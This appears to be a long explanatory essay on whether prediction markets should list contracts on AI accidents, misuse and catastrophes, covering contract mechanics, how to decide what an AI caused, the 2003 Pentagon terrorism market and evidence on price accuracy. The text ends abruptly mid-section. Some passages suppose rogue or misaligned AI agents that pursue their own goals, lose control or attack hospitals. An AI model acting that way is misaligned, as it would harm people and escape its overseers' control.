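# Should there be markets on AI accidents, misuse and catastrophes?

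## What a market on an AI incident is

A market on an AI incident lets people trade contracts that pay out if an artificial intelligence system helps to cause a stated harm, such as a fatal crash or a disaster that kills thousands. People already trade similar contracts on elections, interest rates, the weather and sport, but they disagree about whether to allow them on harm from AI. The public might get early warning of harm from the prices, and a firm that stands to lose money when an AI system fails could use the contracts to offset some of the loss. But anyone who can cause the harm could also use them to profit from it, and many people think it is wrong to profit from a disaster at all. Much of the argument predates modern AI. The Pentagon abandoned a planned market on terrorism in 2003, and US law lets a regulator forbid contracts on terrorism, war and a few other subjects.

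### How an event contract works

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade such contracts.

A market on an AI incident might offer a contract on whether a self-driving vehicle will kill ten or more people in one crash in 2027. Ann thinks it might, and buys a YES share for 4 cents. Somebody has to take the other side, so Ben buys a NO share for 96 cents. The exchange holds the combined $1 and pays it, minus any fee, to Ann if the crash happens and to Ben if it doesn't. Before fees, Ann would make a profit of 96 cents or Ben would make 4 cents. Users trade against one another rather than against a bookmaker, which the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* treats as a basic feature of prediction markets.

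Ann can also sell her shares before the market resolves. Suppose she paid $40 for 1,000 YES shares, and a near miss in March pushes the price to 10 cents. She could then sell them for $100. If she keeps them and the crash happens, she collects $1,000.

The 4-cent price can be read as a 4% chance because of how traders respond to it. If a trader thinks the chance of the crash is *p*, a YES share brings in *p* dollars on average and costs $0.04, so the average profit is *p* − 0.04, which is positive only when *p* is above 4%. A trader who believes the chance is 10% will buy YES and push the price up, while one who believes it is 1% will buy NO and push it down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of prediction markets, accepts this reading in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*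 (2026), which credits market prices with informational value about the probability of the event.

The figure is only roughly 4%, partly because buying and selling prices differ. Polymarket, a real-money exchange, runs a market on the AI company Anthropic's stock-market debut called *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* In November 2026, a YES share in the lowest band (under $1.25 trillion) cost 2.4 cents and a NO share cost 99.4 cents. Buying NO at 99.4 cents amounts to selling YES at 0.6 cents. The site displayed the midpoint, 1.5%, but the trading prices were consistent with any probability from 0.6% to 2.4%. A gap of about two cents hardly matters for a likely event, but for a rare disaster it can mean a fourfold difference in the estimated risk.

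Time distorts the price as well. Ben ties up 96 cents for a year to earn 4, a return of about 4.2%. If a savings account pays the same he has no reason to bother, even if he is certain that no crash will happen, and the price can sit at 4 cents without anyone believing in it. (An exchange that pays interest on stakes removes much of this effect.)

### Accidents, misuse, catastrophes and yearly totals

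An AI incident is harm that an AI system helped cause. It is an accident if nobody intended the harm, and misuse if somebody used the AI to cause it on purpose. A catastrophe is an accident or misuse that causes harm on a very large scale.

People who write betting questions already separate accidents from deliberate harm. Many of them do so on Manifold, a site where the stakes are mostly a play currency called mana (Ṁ). *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a threshold of $100 million in damage during 2026 and resolves NO if the losses come from human misuse. Another question, on whether an AI agent will seriously damage its own company, if that company is worth over $10 billion, excludes any agent that someone deployed to do damage. *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* counts only harm that someone caused on purpose, not accidents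 or negligence.

The four contracts below are inventions, one for each kind of incident and one for a yearly total.

| Contract | Pays $1 if, during 2027, ... | Evidence for settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | a fault in a self-driving system causes one crash in the United States that kills at least ten people | the final report of the federal crash investigators |
| Misuse | attackers use an AI agent to break into a US hospital group, which has to turn away emergency patients for at least 24 hours | an FBI statement or an indictment that describes the agent's part |
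| Catastrophe | a single event, with an AI system as a primary cause, kills at least 1,000 people or does $100 billion of damage | the report of an official inquiry |
| Yearly total | more than 500 AI incidents occur, by the count of a named public database | the database's count on 31 March 2028 |

In the accident, misuse and catastrophe contracts, a single crash or attack changes the payout from nothing to a dollar. One event has much less effect on the yearly total of incidents. According to the background note to Manifold's loss-of-control question, there were 149 documented AI incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, so one more would have raised the 2024 count by less than half a percent. Manifold already has markets of both kinds. *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* adds up deaths from separate AI systems within 365 days. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting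 in $1b of losses*, the losses from several smaller incidents can't be combined to resolve the market YES.

A catastrophe contract also needs a threshold low enough that some traders would survive to be paid. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a survey of forecasting questions, notes that a bet on human extinction can never pay the YES side, so traders have a reason to buy NO however likely they think extinction is.

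### Four worries about such contracts

Outcome manipulation means causing or preventing the event to win the bet. For example, a criminal could buy YES shares in the misuse contract and then use an AI agent to attack a hospital. A NO holder who pays for better hospital security is also manipulating the outcome, though few people would object. Markets on other events raise the same fear. In July 2026 the US exchange Kalshi won regulators' approval for contracts on flight cancellations, and social media users warned that troublemakers might force an airport to shut so that their bets would pay. Kalshi shelved the plan, then returned with a narrower contract on whether more than half the flights into New York's JFK would be cancelled on two dates in October, according to Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026).

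Price manipulation means moving the price to mislead the people who read it, without changing the event itself. For example, an AI company facing a vote on a safety bill could buy NO shares in the catastrophe contract until YES falls from 8 cents to 2, and its lobbyists could then quote the 2% to legislators. The cost depends on market depth, which is how much money a trader can stake before the price moves by a given amount.

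Insider trading means trading on knowledge that is not public and that the trader has a duty to keep confidential. For example, an engineer might learn at work that her company's self-driving software caused a fatal crash, and buy YES shares in the accident contract before the company tells anyone. She would have broken a confidence and taken money from people who could not have known what she knew, even though she did not cause the crash and her trade may make the price more accurate. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer in a case of this general kind, over $1.2 million made on Polymarket, according to Fortune's *Polymarket* page.

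The term "moral hazard" causes the most confusion. In its strict sense, from insurance, it means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A hospital group that owns enough YES shares to cover the cost of an AI-run attack might stop paying for a night security team. The group has less reason to prevent an attack, though it doesn't want one or try to cause one. People arguing about prediction markets often use the term to mean outcome manipulation, such as sabotage. Manipulation requires intent, unlike carelessness, and a rule that stops one may do nothing about the other.

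### What people can bet on now

According to the CFTC, more than $25 billion of event contracts traded on registered US prediction markets in 2025. The business has grown fast since the first registered exchange in 2004, but it is still tiny compared with the US futures market, which has a notional value of roughly $31 trillion. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures. Trading in these contracts came to $3.8 billion in total, with a median of $82,000 per contract.

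The AI contracts with real money behind them tend instead to concern companies, milestones and politics, and none of the examples here pays out on an injury or a death. In April 2026 Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a tracker of Polymarket data, listed two open questions under the AI tag: whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had built artificial general intelligence (16%), and whether a moratorium on AI data centers would pass by then (about 97%). On 10 October Polymarket's traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing its AI training by the end of the month (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026) and a 6% chance on a financial crash in AI that year (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). The contracts on Anthropic's valuation had drawn $319,365 by November.

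Part of the reason is that the exchanges restrict what they list. Fortune (2026) reported during the Iran war that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says the site allows no markets directly tied to deaths. On its face, that policy would rule out the accident contract above and at least half of the catastrophe contract. Polymarket is less strict, but 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that it took down a question on a nuclear detonation within hours, after users had traded close to a million dollars on it.

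People who want to forecast AI harm mostly do it for mana, or for nothing. The most carefully worked out question is Manifold's on an AI incident causing $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths. Its author counts each death as $10 million of damage, so the two thresholds are equal, and 40 deaths plus $600 million of other damage would also qualify. The harm has to come from one event. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, nor does a market crash that soon reverses. In October 2025 traders gave such an incident an 8% chance by the end of that year, 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 71% by the end of 2030. Three months earlier the figure for 2026 had been 34%. Seventy-one people had traded, and the total volume was about Ṁ5,000.

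Other questions have even fewer traders, so their prices are closer to a handful of opinions than to a market price. The loss-of-control question stood at 25% in May 2026 with 26 traders. In February, a Manifold question on whether an AI system would be blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by 2035 stood at 73% with six traders. In early 2025, *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found that traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster that kills 10,000 people and 55% to one that kills 1,000. Those prices can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000.

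On Metaculus, a forecasting site without stakes, the crowd in late 2025 gave an 80% chance to an AI malfunction before 2032 that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion, and a 40% chance to one that kills 1,000 or costs $200 billion. In an earlier question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The crowd gave this a 1% chance, and it didn't happen.

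In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a similar question of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. These probabilities are lower than the Metaculus forecast, even though the survey question required fewer deaths and allowed 19 more years. The two crowds may simply disagree, or the difference may come from the survey's much higher damage threshold or the wording on what counts as caused by AI.

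### Deciding what an AI caused

Settlement means deciding, under the contract's written terms, whether the event happened and who gets paid. This can be hard even for simple events. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet millions of dollars on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in Bad Bunny's halftime show. She appeared briefly in the background, without a microphone, and the exchanges had to decide whether that counted as a performance, as Steptoe recounts.

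With AI, the hard word to define is "caused". In the hospital attack described earlier, a criminal gave the order, the hospital had ignored a security warning, the company that sells the agent had shipped it with weak safeguards, and the agent found the way in. It doesn't help much to ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI, because the attack might also have failed if any one of the other three had been different.

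Manifold's billion-dollar question covers only harm that follows directly from an AI's decisions, actions or output. The AI also has to be "sufficiently advanced", which rules out ordinary software bugs. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI only acts as a research assistant. When asked about terrorists who build a bomb with ChatGPT, its creator replied that the question would resolve NO if they could have found the design in a manual, and YES if ChatGPT invented a new type with a much bigger explosion.

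Cases involving human checking were harder to settle. One trader asked whether the CrowdStrike outage would already count if ChatGPT or something similar had written the bug behind it. The author was hesitant to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed, edited and submitted. Another trader asked about people who fail to check on an AI when their contract requires it, and the author said that would be a clear YES. But according to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the Metaculus questions on AI malfunction exclude disasters that come from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI. The two sites could therefore resolve the same incident in opposite ways, so the 71% on one and the 80% on the other are probabilities of different events.

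Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* uses another rule, based on legal or moral fault. If an AI designs a bridge that falls down, the AI caused the collapse if no human reviewed the design, but if an engineer reviewed it and signed it off, the engineer did. This rule is at least clear, but it is odd that the same AI mistake could lead to different payouts depending on whether somebody had reviewed the design.

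A stricter standard of proof creates other problems. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, the market's creator wanted direct attribution to an AI system and, for misaligned agents, unambiguous proof that the system had acted maliciously and pursued its own goals. A trader objected that real cases are never direct and unambiguous, so nothing would ever resolve YES, and suggested relying on public incident databases. One database already listed the case of a man who used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel. The creator agreed that this was an AI safety incident but found that it fitted none of the existing categories, and added a new one for the next such crime.

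Even the meaning of "AI" is open to dispute. In *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, a forecaster drafting a version of the 100-deaths question asked for help with the wording. The first example offered in reply was MCAS, the automatic flight-control software blamed for more than 100 deaths on Boeing aircraft, and it is debatable whether MCAS was AI or just software.

Someone has to judge whether an incident meets these terms. On Manifold, it is usually the person who wrote the question. One question, on which company's AI will be responsible for 5,000 American deaths, explicitly leaves responsibility to its creator's judgment. In *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, the creator said that for an engineered disease they would consider how obvious the staff's mistakes were, the laboratory's safety record, and how much of the infectiousness came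 from the AI, and admitted that it was a hard question. The 1,000-deaths question instead requires an official report or a major news organization to name the AI as a primary cause. That takes the decision away from an interested party, but an official finding can take a year or more, and an investigator who lists several contributing causes may never name a primary one.

Declaring a tie doesn't solve the problem either. The creator of the billion-dollar question, which used play money, planned to cancel the bets for any year with only borderline incidents. A trader pointed out that cancelling would also take back profits from people who had bought early and sold at a higher price, and asked for a partial payout instead. The creator was willing to try 50%, but thought any finer percentage too subjective. Polymarket uses real money, and its disputes go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency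 token called UMA, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. If the hospital attack were disputed there, those holders would have to decide how much of it was the agent's doing.

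## The Pentagon's terrorism market of 2003

In July 2003, the US government was days away from signing up traders for a market for betting on political events in the Middle East, including violent ones. The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Two senators denounced it on 28 July, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Much of what supporters and critics said that week has come up again in later disputes about markets on disasters.

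### What DARPA planned to open

DARPA paid for PAM through a program called FutureMAP, short for Futures Markets Applied to Prediction. A small company, Net Exchange, was building the market, and the Economist Intelligence Unit was to supply the data for settling contracts. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked with the builders. *Betting On Terror* (Bailey, 2003) credits him with the concept.

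FutureMAP came from an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former aide to President Reagan. Congress already distrusted that office because of its Total Information Awareness program, a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism.

Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, describes the design. The market was to cover Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. One set of contracts would track quarterly indices of each country's economic health, civil stability and military disposition, and of US involvement there. A second set would track global indicators of economic conditions and conflict. DARPA planned to start trading in both on 1 October 2003, and to add contracts on specific events, such as US recognition of Palestine by a certain date, as they became relevant. It is hard to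 win an index contract by causing a single event, because one event barely changes the index, just as one more accident barely changes a yearly total of AI incidents.

Traders could also bet on combinations of events. Looney reproduces an example from PAM's website that pairs the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of hostilities. It gave these illustrative prices:

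| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordanian monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordanian monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Read as probabilities, these prices imply a 35% overall chance of an overthrow in Jordan. The chance is 60% (0.30 ÷ 0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives and 10% (0.05 ÷ 0.50) if it falls. An analyst could see from the difference how closely traders thought the two outcomes were linked, but could not see this from a single price of 35 cents.

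With so many possible bets, traders would often have found nobody to take the other side. The government therefore planned to act as market maker, taking the other side itself. It expected to lose money on average to well-informed traders, but a $100 limit on bets would keep the losses small. The Pentagon would therefore sometimes have paid the winners itself, though Wyden told reporters that losers would fund winners, as in any bet.

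DARPA planned to register 1,000 traders at first and have at least 10,000 by January 2004. Hanson later said that trading would have begun with 100 traders. The site promised that government agencies would neither trade nor see the traders' identities or funds, according to the Associated Press (2003).

DARPA had spent about $600,000 on PAM and planned to spend another $149,000. The $8 million that politicians and newspapers quoted was the budget request for all of FutureMAP over the next two years.

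### How much of it was about terrorism

The most notorious contracts came from a sample screen on the website. It showed four possible events: the overthrow of the king of Jordan, the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack, and US recognition of Palestine. North Korea wasn't one of the market's eight countries. *DARPA and the Futures Market*, a Senate speech by Dorgan (2003), added a bioterrorist attack on Israel to the examples from the site.

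Looney says that assassinations were never officially listed as a likely market, and that critics were somewhat unfair to concentrate on them. He says a typical bet would have been on whether US troops would leave Saudi Arabia or whether Egypt's currency would fall by 20%. The journalist James Surowiecki, who defended PAM in several online discussions, also said that the vast majority of its contracts had nothing to do with specific attacks. But he thought DARPA probably would have offered a contract on a major terrorist attack on US soil within two years.

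Violence was still part of the plan, which included markets on changes of regime. DARPA's own worked example was the overthrow of a monarchy. According to Dorgan, the site also invited bets on the number of US military deaths. Roll Call's *One Defense Program Down, One to Go for Dorgan and Wyden* (2003) quotes a release in which DARPA defended FutureMAP and said it aimed to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". The senators were wrong about what most traders would have bet on, but they were right that the program was connected with terrorism.

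### The cancellation

The Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota held their press conference on 28 July, four days before registration was due to open. According to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan called the project "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". Dorgan asked how Americans would feel if a foreign government took bets on the assassination of an American politician. Wyden said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI rather than buy contracts. He also told reporters that the two senators were relying only on the website.

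Dorgan said the site came down within a couple of hours. On Tuesday Hillary Clinton told a Senate hearing that the system would be "a futures market on death", and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, asked how long it would be before traders tried to cause the events they had bet on, according to CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003). Republicans also objected. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, spoke to the head of DARPA and announced that the project was over, less than 24 hours after the senators had made it public, according to The Washington Times (2003).

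According to The Washington Times, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said the agency had already been struggling with hard technical problems, such as the risk that terrorists would manipulate the prices, and saw no sense in continuing after the new objections.

Dorgan wanted the market closed, and he also said at Tuesday's press conference that whoever thought of it should no longer be on the public payroll, according to the transcript, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003). Poindexter had resigned by Thursday. The senators responded by renewing their call for Congress to close the rest of his program, according to *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (2003), from Wyden's office. They had been fighting that program for months, and the Senate had already voted to cut off its money, so PAM might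 have met less opposition if it had belonged to another office.

### Would a terrorist who trades give himself away?

At the first press conference, Wyden asked what would stop terrorists from using the market, either to raise money for more attacks or to mislead the authorities about their plans. In Bailey's article, Hanson responded to the first concern by arguing that a terrorist who bets on his own attack is selling information. "We're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do," he said, comparing this to the ordinary practice of paying informants.

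The reply has some force. If a terrorist buys enough YES shares to make a large profit, he pushes up the price, and a sudden rise in the price of shares in an attack on one embassy would be useful information for its guards. DARPA was hoping for this, and its website suggested that markets might give early warning because they react quickly to knowledge that only a few traders have.

But a trade would alert people only if it were large enough to notice. Ted (2003), in *Roll the bones*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, pointed out that there are hundreds of thousands of possible targets, each very unlikely to be hit. A small bet on any one of them would therefore pay well without alerting anyone. At 2 cents a share, for example, $100 buys 5,000 shares, which pay $5,000 if the attack happens.

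Surowiecki replied in the comments that PAM would not have offered contracts as specific as an attack on a named building. That removes the cheap long-shot bets, but also most of the market's value as a warning, because the police can do little with the news that an attack somewhere in the United States has become more likely.

PAM's $100 limit has a similar drawback. Looney argues that it would have made large profits from terrorism highly unlikely, and he is surely right that nobody would run a terrorist cell for $4,900. But the limit stops terrorists from raising money on the market largely by giving them no reason to bet, and if they don't bet, Hanson's bribe would get no information from them. The bribe might still tempt a driver or a cousin who has overheard the plan, and the reply may be strongest when applied to such people.

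The trade also has to come early enough for the authorities to act on it. A terrorist could wait to buy until an hour before the bomb goes off, which would leave them an hour to notice the price, decide that it means something and find the bomb. They couldn't question him, because they wouldn't know who he is. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote, in an article that a reader quoted under Ted's post, that anonymous trading invites manipulation, but that people who know about terrorism would be reluctant to trade without anonymity.

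Police can also pay an informant for a tip that stops an attack, whereas a YES share pays only if the attack happens. To profit from revealing a plot that the police then stop, a trader must sell his shares after the price rises but before the police succeed. If he keeps them, he has a financial interest in the police ignoring his warning.

Ted saw that this could defeat the market's purpose. Suppose a plot has an 80% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes, and the police step in whenever the price passes 20 cents, which cuts the chance to 8%. While the price is below 20 cents, a YES share is worth 80 cents, so informed traders buy. Once the price passes 20 cents, the share is worth only 8 cents, so they sell. The price therefore hovers around 20 cents. It would also hover there if the original chance were 25%, so the police can't tell a probable attack from a fairly unlikely one.

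DARPA knew about this problem. In a statement quoted in a news story that 16 Beaver Group reposted, it listed as one of its main uncertainties whether people would keep trading once the authorities were using the market to prevent attacks. Surowiecki answered that intelligence agencies would watch changes in the price as well as its level. Another commenter noted that if the price stays high after new security measures, that is useful evidence that the measures are too weak. Both replies are reasonable if security tightens gradually and traders can see it happening, but they don't help much with a single secret plot that the police either stop or don't.

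Looney called this objection a straw man, because PAM was unlikely to offer contracts on events that the authorities could so easily prevent. That is a fair defense of PAM but not of markets on attacks. *Terrorism Futures* (Peter, 2005) describes how Hanson later defended those markets too, arguing that traders might know something about which methods and targets terrorists would choose.

In answer to the second half of Wyden's question, about misleading the authorities, Bailey imagines contracts on 50 Middle Eastern leaders, with one assassination in an average year, so that each contract trades at about 2 cents. Terrorists who want to draw attention away from their real target buy contracts on the death of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, until the price reaches 4 cents. Bailey says this would mislead the authorities very little, and that other traders will take the terrorists' money when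 Mubarak survives. But if a rise from 2 cents to 4 is too small to mislead the authorities, it is also too small to warn them when the buyers really do mean to kill Mubarak.

None of this answers Daschle's worry that traders would cause an attack because they had bet on it. Hanson assumes in his reply that the attack is already planned, and asks whether the market helps to reveal it. If the bet is the reason for the attack, the information is valuable only to the extent that it stops a plot the market created.

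### Hanson's study of the press

Hanson thought that PAM had lost to an uninformed public, and he tried to show it with statistics. His working paper, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, covers 396 pieces of media coverage. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2005), explains that independent raters scored each piece on a seven-point scale from least to most favorable. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that a journalist might be well informed. More favorable pieces tended to

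- mention someone with firsthand knowledge of the project
- appear later
- be longer
- be news rather than opinion
- appear in a more prestigious publication
- appear in a publication that came out less often.

Caplan thought the most natural interpretation was that journalists who knew more about the market liked it more. Hanson concluded that public policy had followed the uninformed view.

Hanson had helped to create PAM, but independent raters graded its coverage. His interest in the result still matters because the conclusion depends on treating the six signs as measures of knowledge, and several of them could produce the same pattern for other reasons. For example, the people with firsthand knowledge of PAM were mostly those building it, so a reporter who mentioned them was likely to pass on their side of the story. News reports also usually sound milder than editorials, however much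 the writer knows.

The timing of the articles is also ambiguous. Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, includes a *Chicago Sun-Times* article of 30 July celebrating the end of a "harebrained" mission and the economist Hal Varian's defense of the project a day later, "A Good Idea With Bad Press". Writers may have learned more as the days passed, or most critics may have lost interest once the project was cancelled, while its supporters still had a reason to write. One reader of Caplan's post suggested that it takes longer to think of a rationale for a bad idea.

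Even if the better-informed journalists did favor PAM, they could have known only what it was meant to do, because no one had seen it work.

### A market that never opened

*The Policy Analysis Market* (Hanson, 2007) called the project a thwarted experiment. No trader ever placed a bet, so there are no prices to compare with events and no evidence on whether terrorists would have tried to profit from the market. PAM therefore provides no data to support either the people who cite it as proof that such markets are dangerous or those who cite it as a lost chance to prevent attacks.

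The market may not have opened on time. In the comments on Caplan's post, a reader called dsquared said that the site consisted of five simple web pages, with no sign of rules for settlement, arrangements for holding traders' money or a procedure for disputes. Hanson answered that the builders had tested prototype software in the lab, had made a lot of progress on many of the other problems, and had been only a month from trading with the first users. He declined to find documents to prove this 18 months after the cancellation for someone who had no funding to offer.

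The episode is better evidence about politics. A few examples on a web page came to define the whole project, although most of the planned contracts were on subjects like economic growth and civil stability. An exchange that listed a hundred contracts on yearly totals of AI incidents and one on a massacre would probably become known for the massacre contract.

DARPA might have met the objections more easily by leaving out violence, but it would then have learned less about what it most wanted to know. Looney thought PAM would work best on general political and economic questions, and much less well on immediate threats to national security. He suggested leaving the general questions to public markets and moving the terrorism forecasts to an internal market, open only to government analysts and perhaps a few chosen outsiders. Net Exchange planned to relaunch PAM privately without contracts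 on violent events, but that version never opened either.

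## What the prices could tell us

The Policy Analysis Market left no prices to check, but Kalshi and Polymarket have since recorded hundreds of millions of trades, and economists have begun to compare the prices with what happened. The results bear on the main argument for markets on AI incidents, which is that their prices would give people information they need. The argument has four premises:

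1. Knowledge of AI risk is scattered among many people.
2. The people who hold it will trade on it.
3. The price is accurate, even for rare events.
4. Somebody will act on the price.

### What there is to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered knowledge better than any central planner could. His argument fits some AI risks well. Before an attack on a hospital group, a technician might know that the backups don't work, a security researcher might have watched an AI agent get past the brand of firewall the hospitals use, and an insurer might have noticed a rise in claims. None of them could estimate the chance of an attack well, but each could move the price a little in the right direction by trading.

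The idea fits catastrophes less well. Whether an AI system kills thousands of people in 2030 may depend on how a model that nobody has built yet behaves in a situation that nobody has tested, and traders can only pool knowledge that somebody has. Some of the relevant knowledge that does exist is held by a few AI companies, whose employees may not be allowed to trade on it.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examines 41.6 million trades on Kalshi for signs of private knowledge. It compares markets about a single company or person with markets about broad topics such as inflation or a share index. Trades moved prices more in the single-name markets, and the moves lasted, which suggests that some traders had private knowledge. One of these markets was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30 after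 his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and the market settled NO. A contract on a fault in one company's cars would resemble the Bezos market, while a contract on the yearly total of AI incidents would be more like the inflation markets.

### Who would bother to trade

People who know something will trade on it only if they can make enough money, which requires other traders who are willing to lose. Works in Progress's *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) divides traders into savers, gamblers and sharps (skilled traders who look for mispriced bets). Savers stay away because one trader's gain is another's loss, so their money doesn't grow as it would in shares or bonds. Gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024 they had staked only £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. Without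 savers or gamblers, sharps can trade only with each other, and each has reason to wonder why the other is offering the bet. The article concludes that markets on a wide range of niche questions won't work without subsidies.

The boom in prediction markets since then has mostly supported that claim. Gamblers have joined, but they haven't moved on to the useful questions. According to Asterisk, sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. Its reviewer identified 6,797 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could be useful to somebody. Trading in them peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and now runs at about $466 million, while the median volume per market has fallen from $81,000 to $42,000.

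A small market gives people little reason to do research. Suppose a researcher works out that the chance of an AI-run attack on a hospital group is 5%, while YES trades at 1 cent. Her buying raises the price, and by the time it reaches 5 cents she has spent $1,000, at an average of 3 cents a share. Her 33,333 shares will pay $1,667 on average, for a profit of $667, but she has a 95% chance of losing the whole $1,000. That average profit might tempt someone who has already made the estimate, but it won't pay for the month of work needed to make it.

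Careless bettors can keep market makers in a market by covering what they lose to better-informed traders. Bartlett and O'Hara found that people overpaid for YES in single-name markets so regularly that market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract there, compared with 0.82 cents in broad markets. The overpayment more than covered the market makers' losses to better-informed traders. A contract on an AI disaster would have to attract such bettors, or somebody would have to pay for the losses, as DARPA planned to do.

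### How accurate the prices have been

Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 10 cents happen about 10% of the time, events priced at 70 cents about 70% of the time, and so on.

The best results concern economic statistics. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared Kalshi's prices with surveys and futures. Kalshi lists a series of contracts on whether the Fed will set its interest rate above various levels at a given meeting. If YES costs 40 cents on "above 4%" and 22 cents on "above 4.25%", the difference gives an 18% chance that the rate lands between the two. Repeating this for each pair of neighboring contracts gives a probability for every range of rates.

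About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's interest-rate forecasts had nearly the same average error as the New York Fed's survey of professionals. On the day before each Fed meeting since 2022, the outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely was right every time, a better record than the futures market's. Kalshi also beat Bloomberg's consensus forecast on headline inflation, and did about as well as the consensus on core inflation and unemployment.

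Conditions for a market on the Fed's interest rate decisions are close to ideal, because the Fed sets rates about eight times a year, professionals study every hint, and nobody disputes what rate was set. Even so, Diercks and colleagues warn that contracts on extreme outcomes trade so little that their prices are often stale, and that no Kalshi price can go below 1 cent or above 99 cents.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses much more data, with 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. On average, prices are close to calibrated in a contract's last hour, but prices from more than a month ahead are too close to 50%. Le fits a curve that corrects for this by moving them away from 50%. At that range, the average correction for Kalshi contracts turns a 10-cent price into a probability of about 5%, and the correction for political contracts turns it into about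 2%. These figures leave out a second term in Le's formula, which accounts for a general lean toward YES or NO. But Le excludes trades below 5 cents or above 95, where most disaster contracts would trade, and two-thirds of the Kalshi trades are on sport.

Asterisk's review is more relevant because it includes markets on wars, epidemics and bank failures. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no clear relation between trading and accuracy in shorter markets. The useful markets as a whole haven't become more accurate since early 2025.

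One of the misses came from Kalshi's weekly markets on covid, which drew an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and cases did pass that number. Events with a 3% chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. But the traders seem to have expected a familiar situation to continue just before it changed, which is when a warning about AI would be most valuable.

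None of these studies reports accuracy separately for disasters, and measuring it would take a very long record. Suppose an exchange lists 100 contracts on unrelated disasters, each at 1 cent. If the prices are right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the true risks are ten times lower, the chance is 90%. Seeing none of the 100 disasters happen would therefore be only weak evidence that the prices were too high.

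### Why unlikely events cost too much

Gamblers at racetracks have long overpaid for longshots, which economists call the favorite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the same bias in 313,972 Kalshi prices, all from the last ten days before a market closed. People who bought shares at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. A 5-cent share that wins 3% of the time is off by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, and anyone who reads the price as a probability will overestimate the risk by two-thirds.

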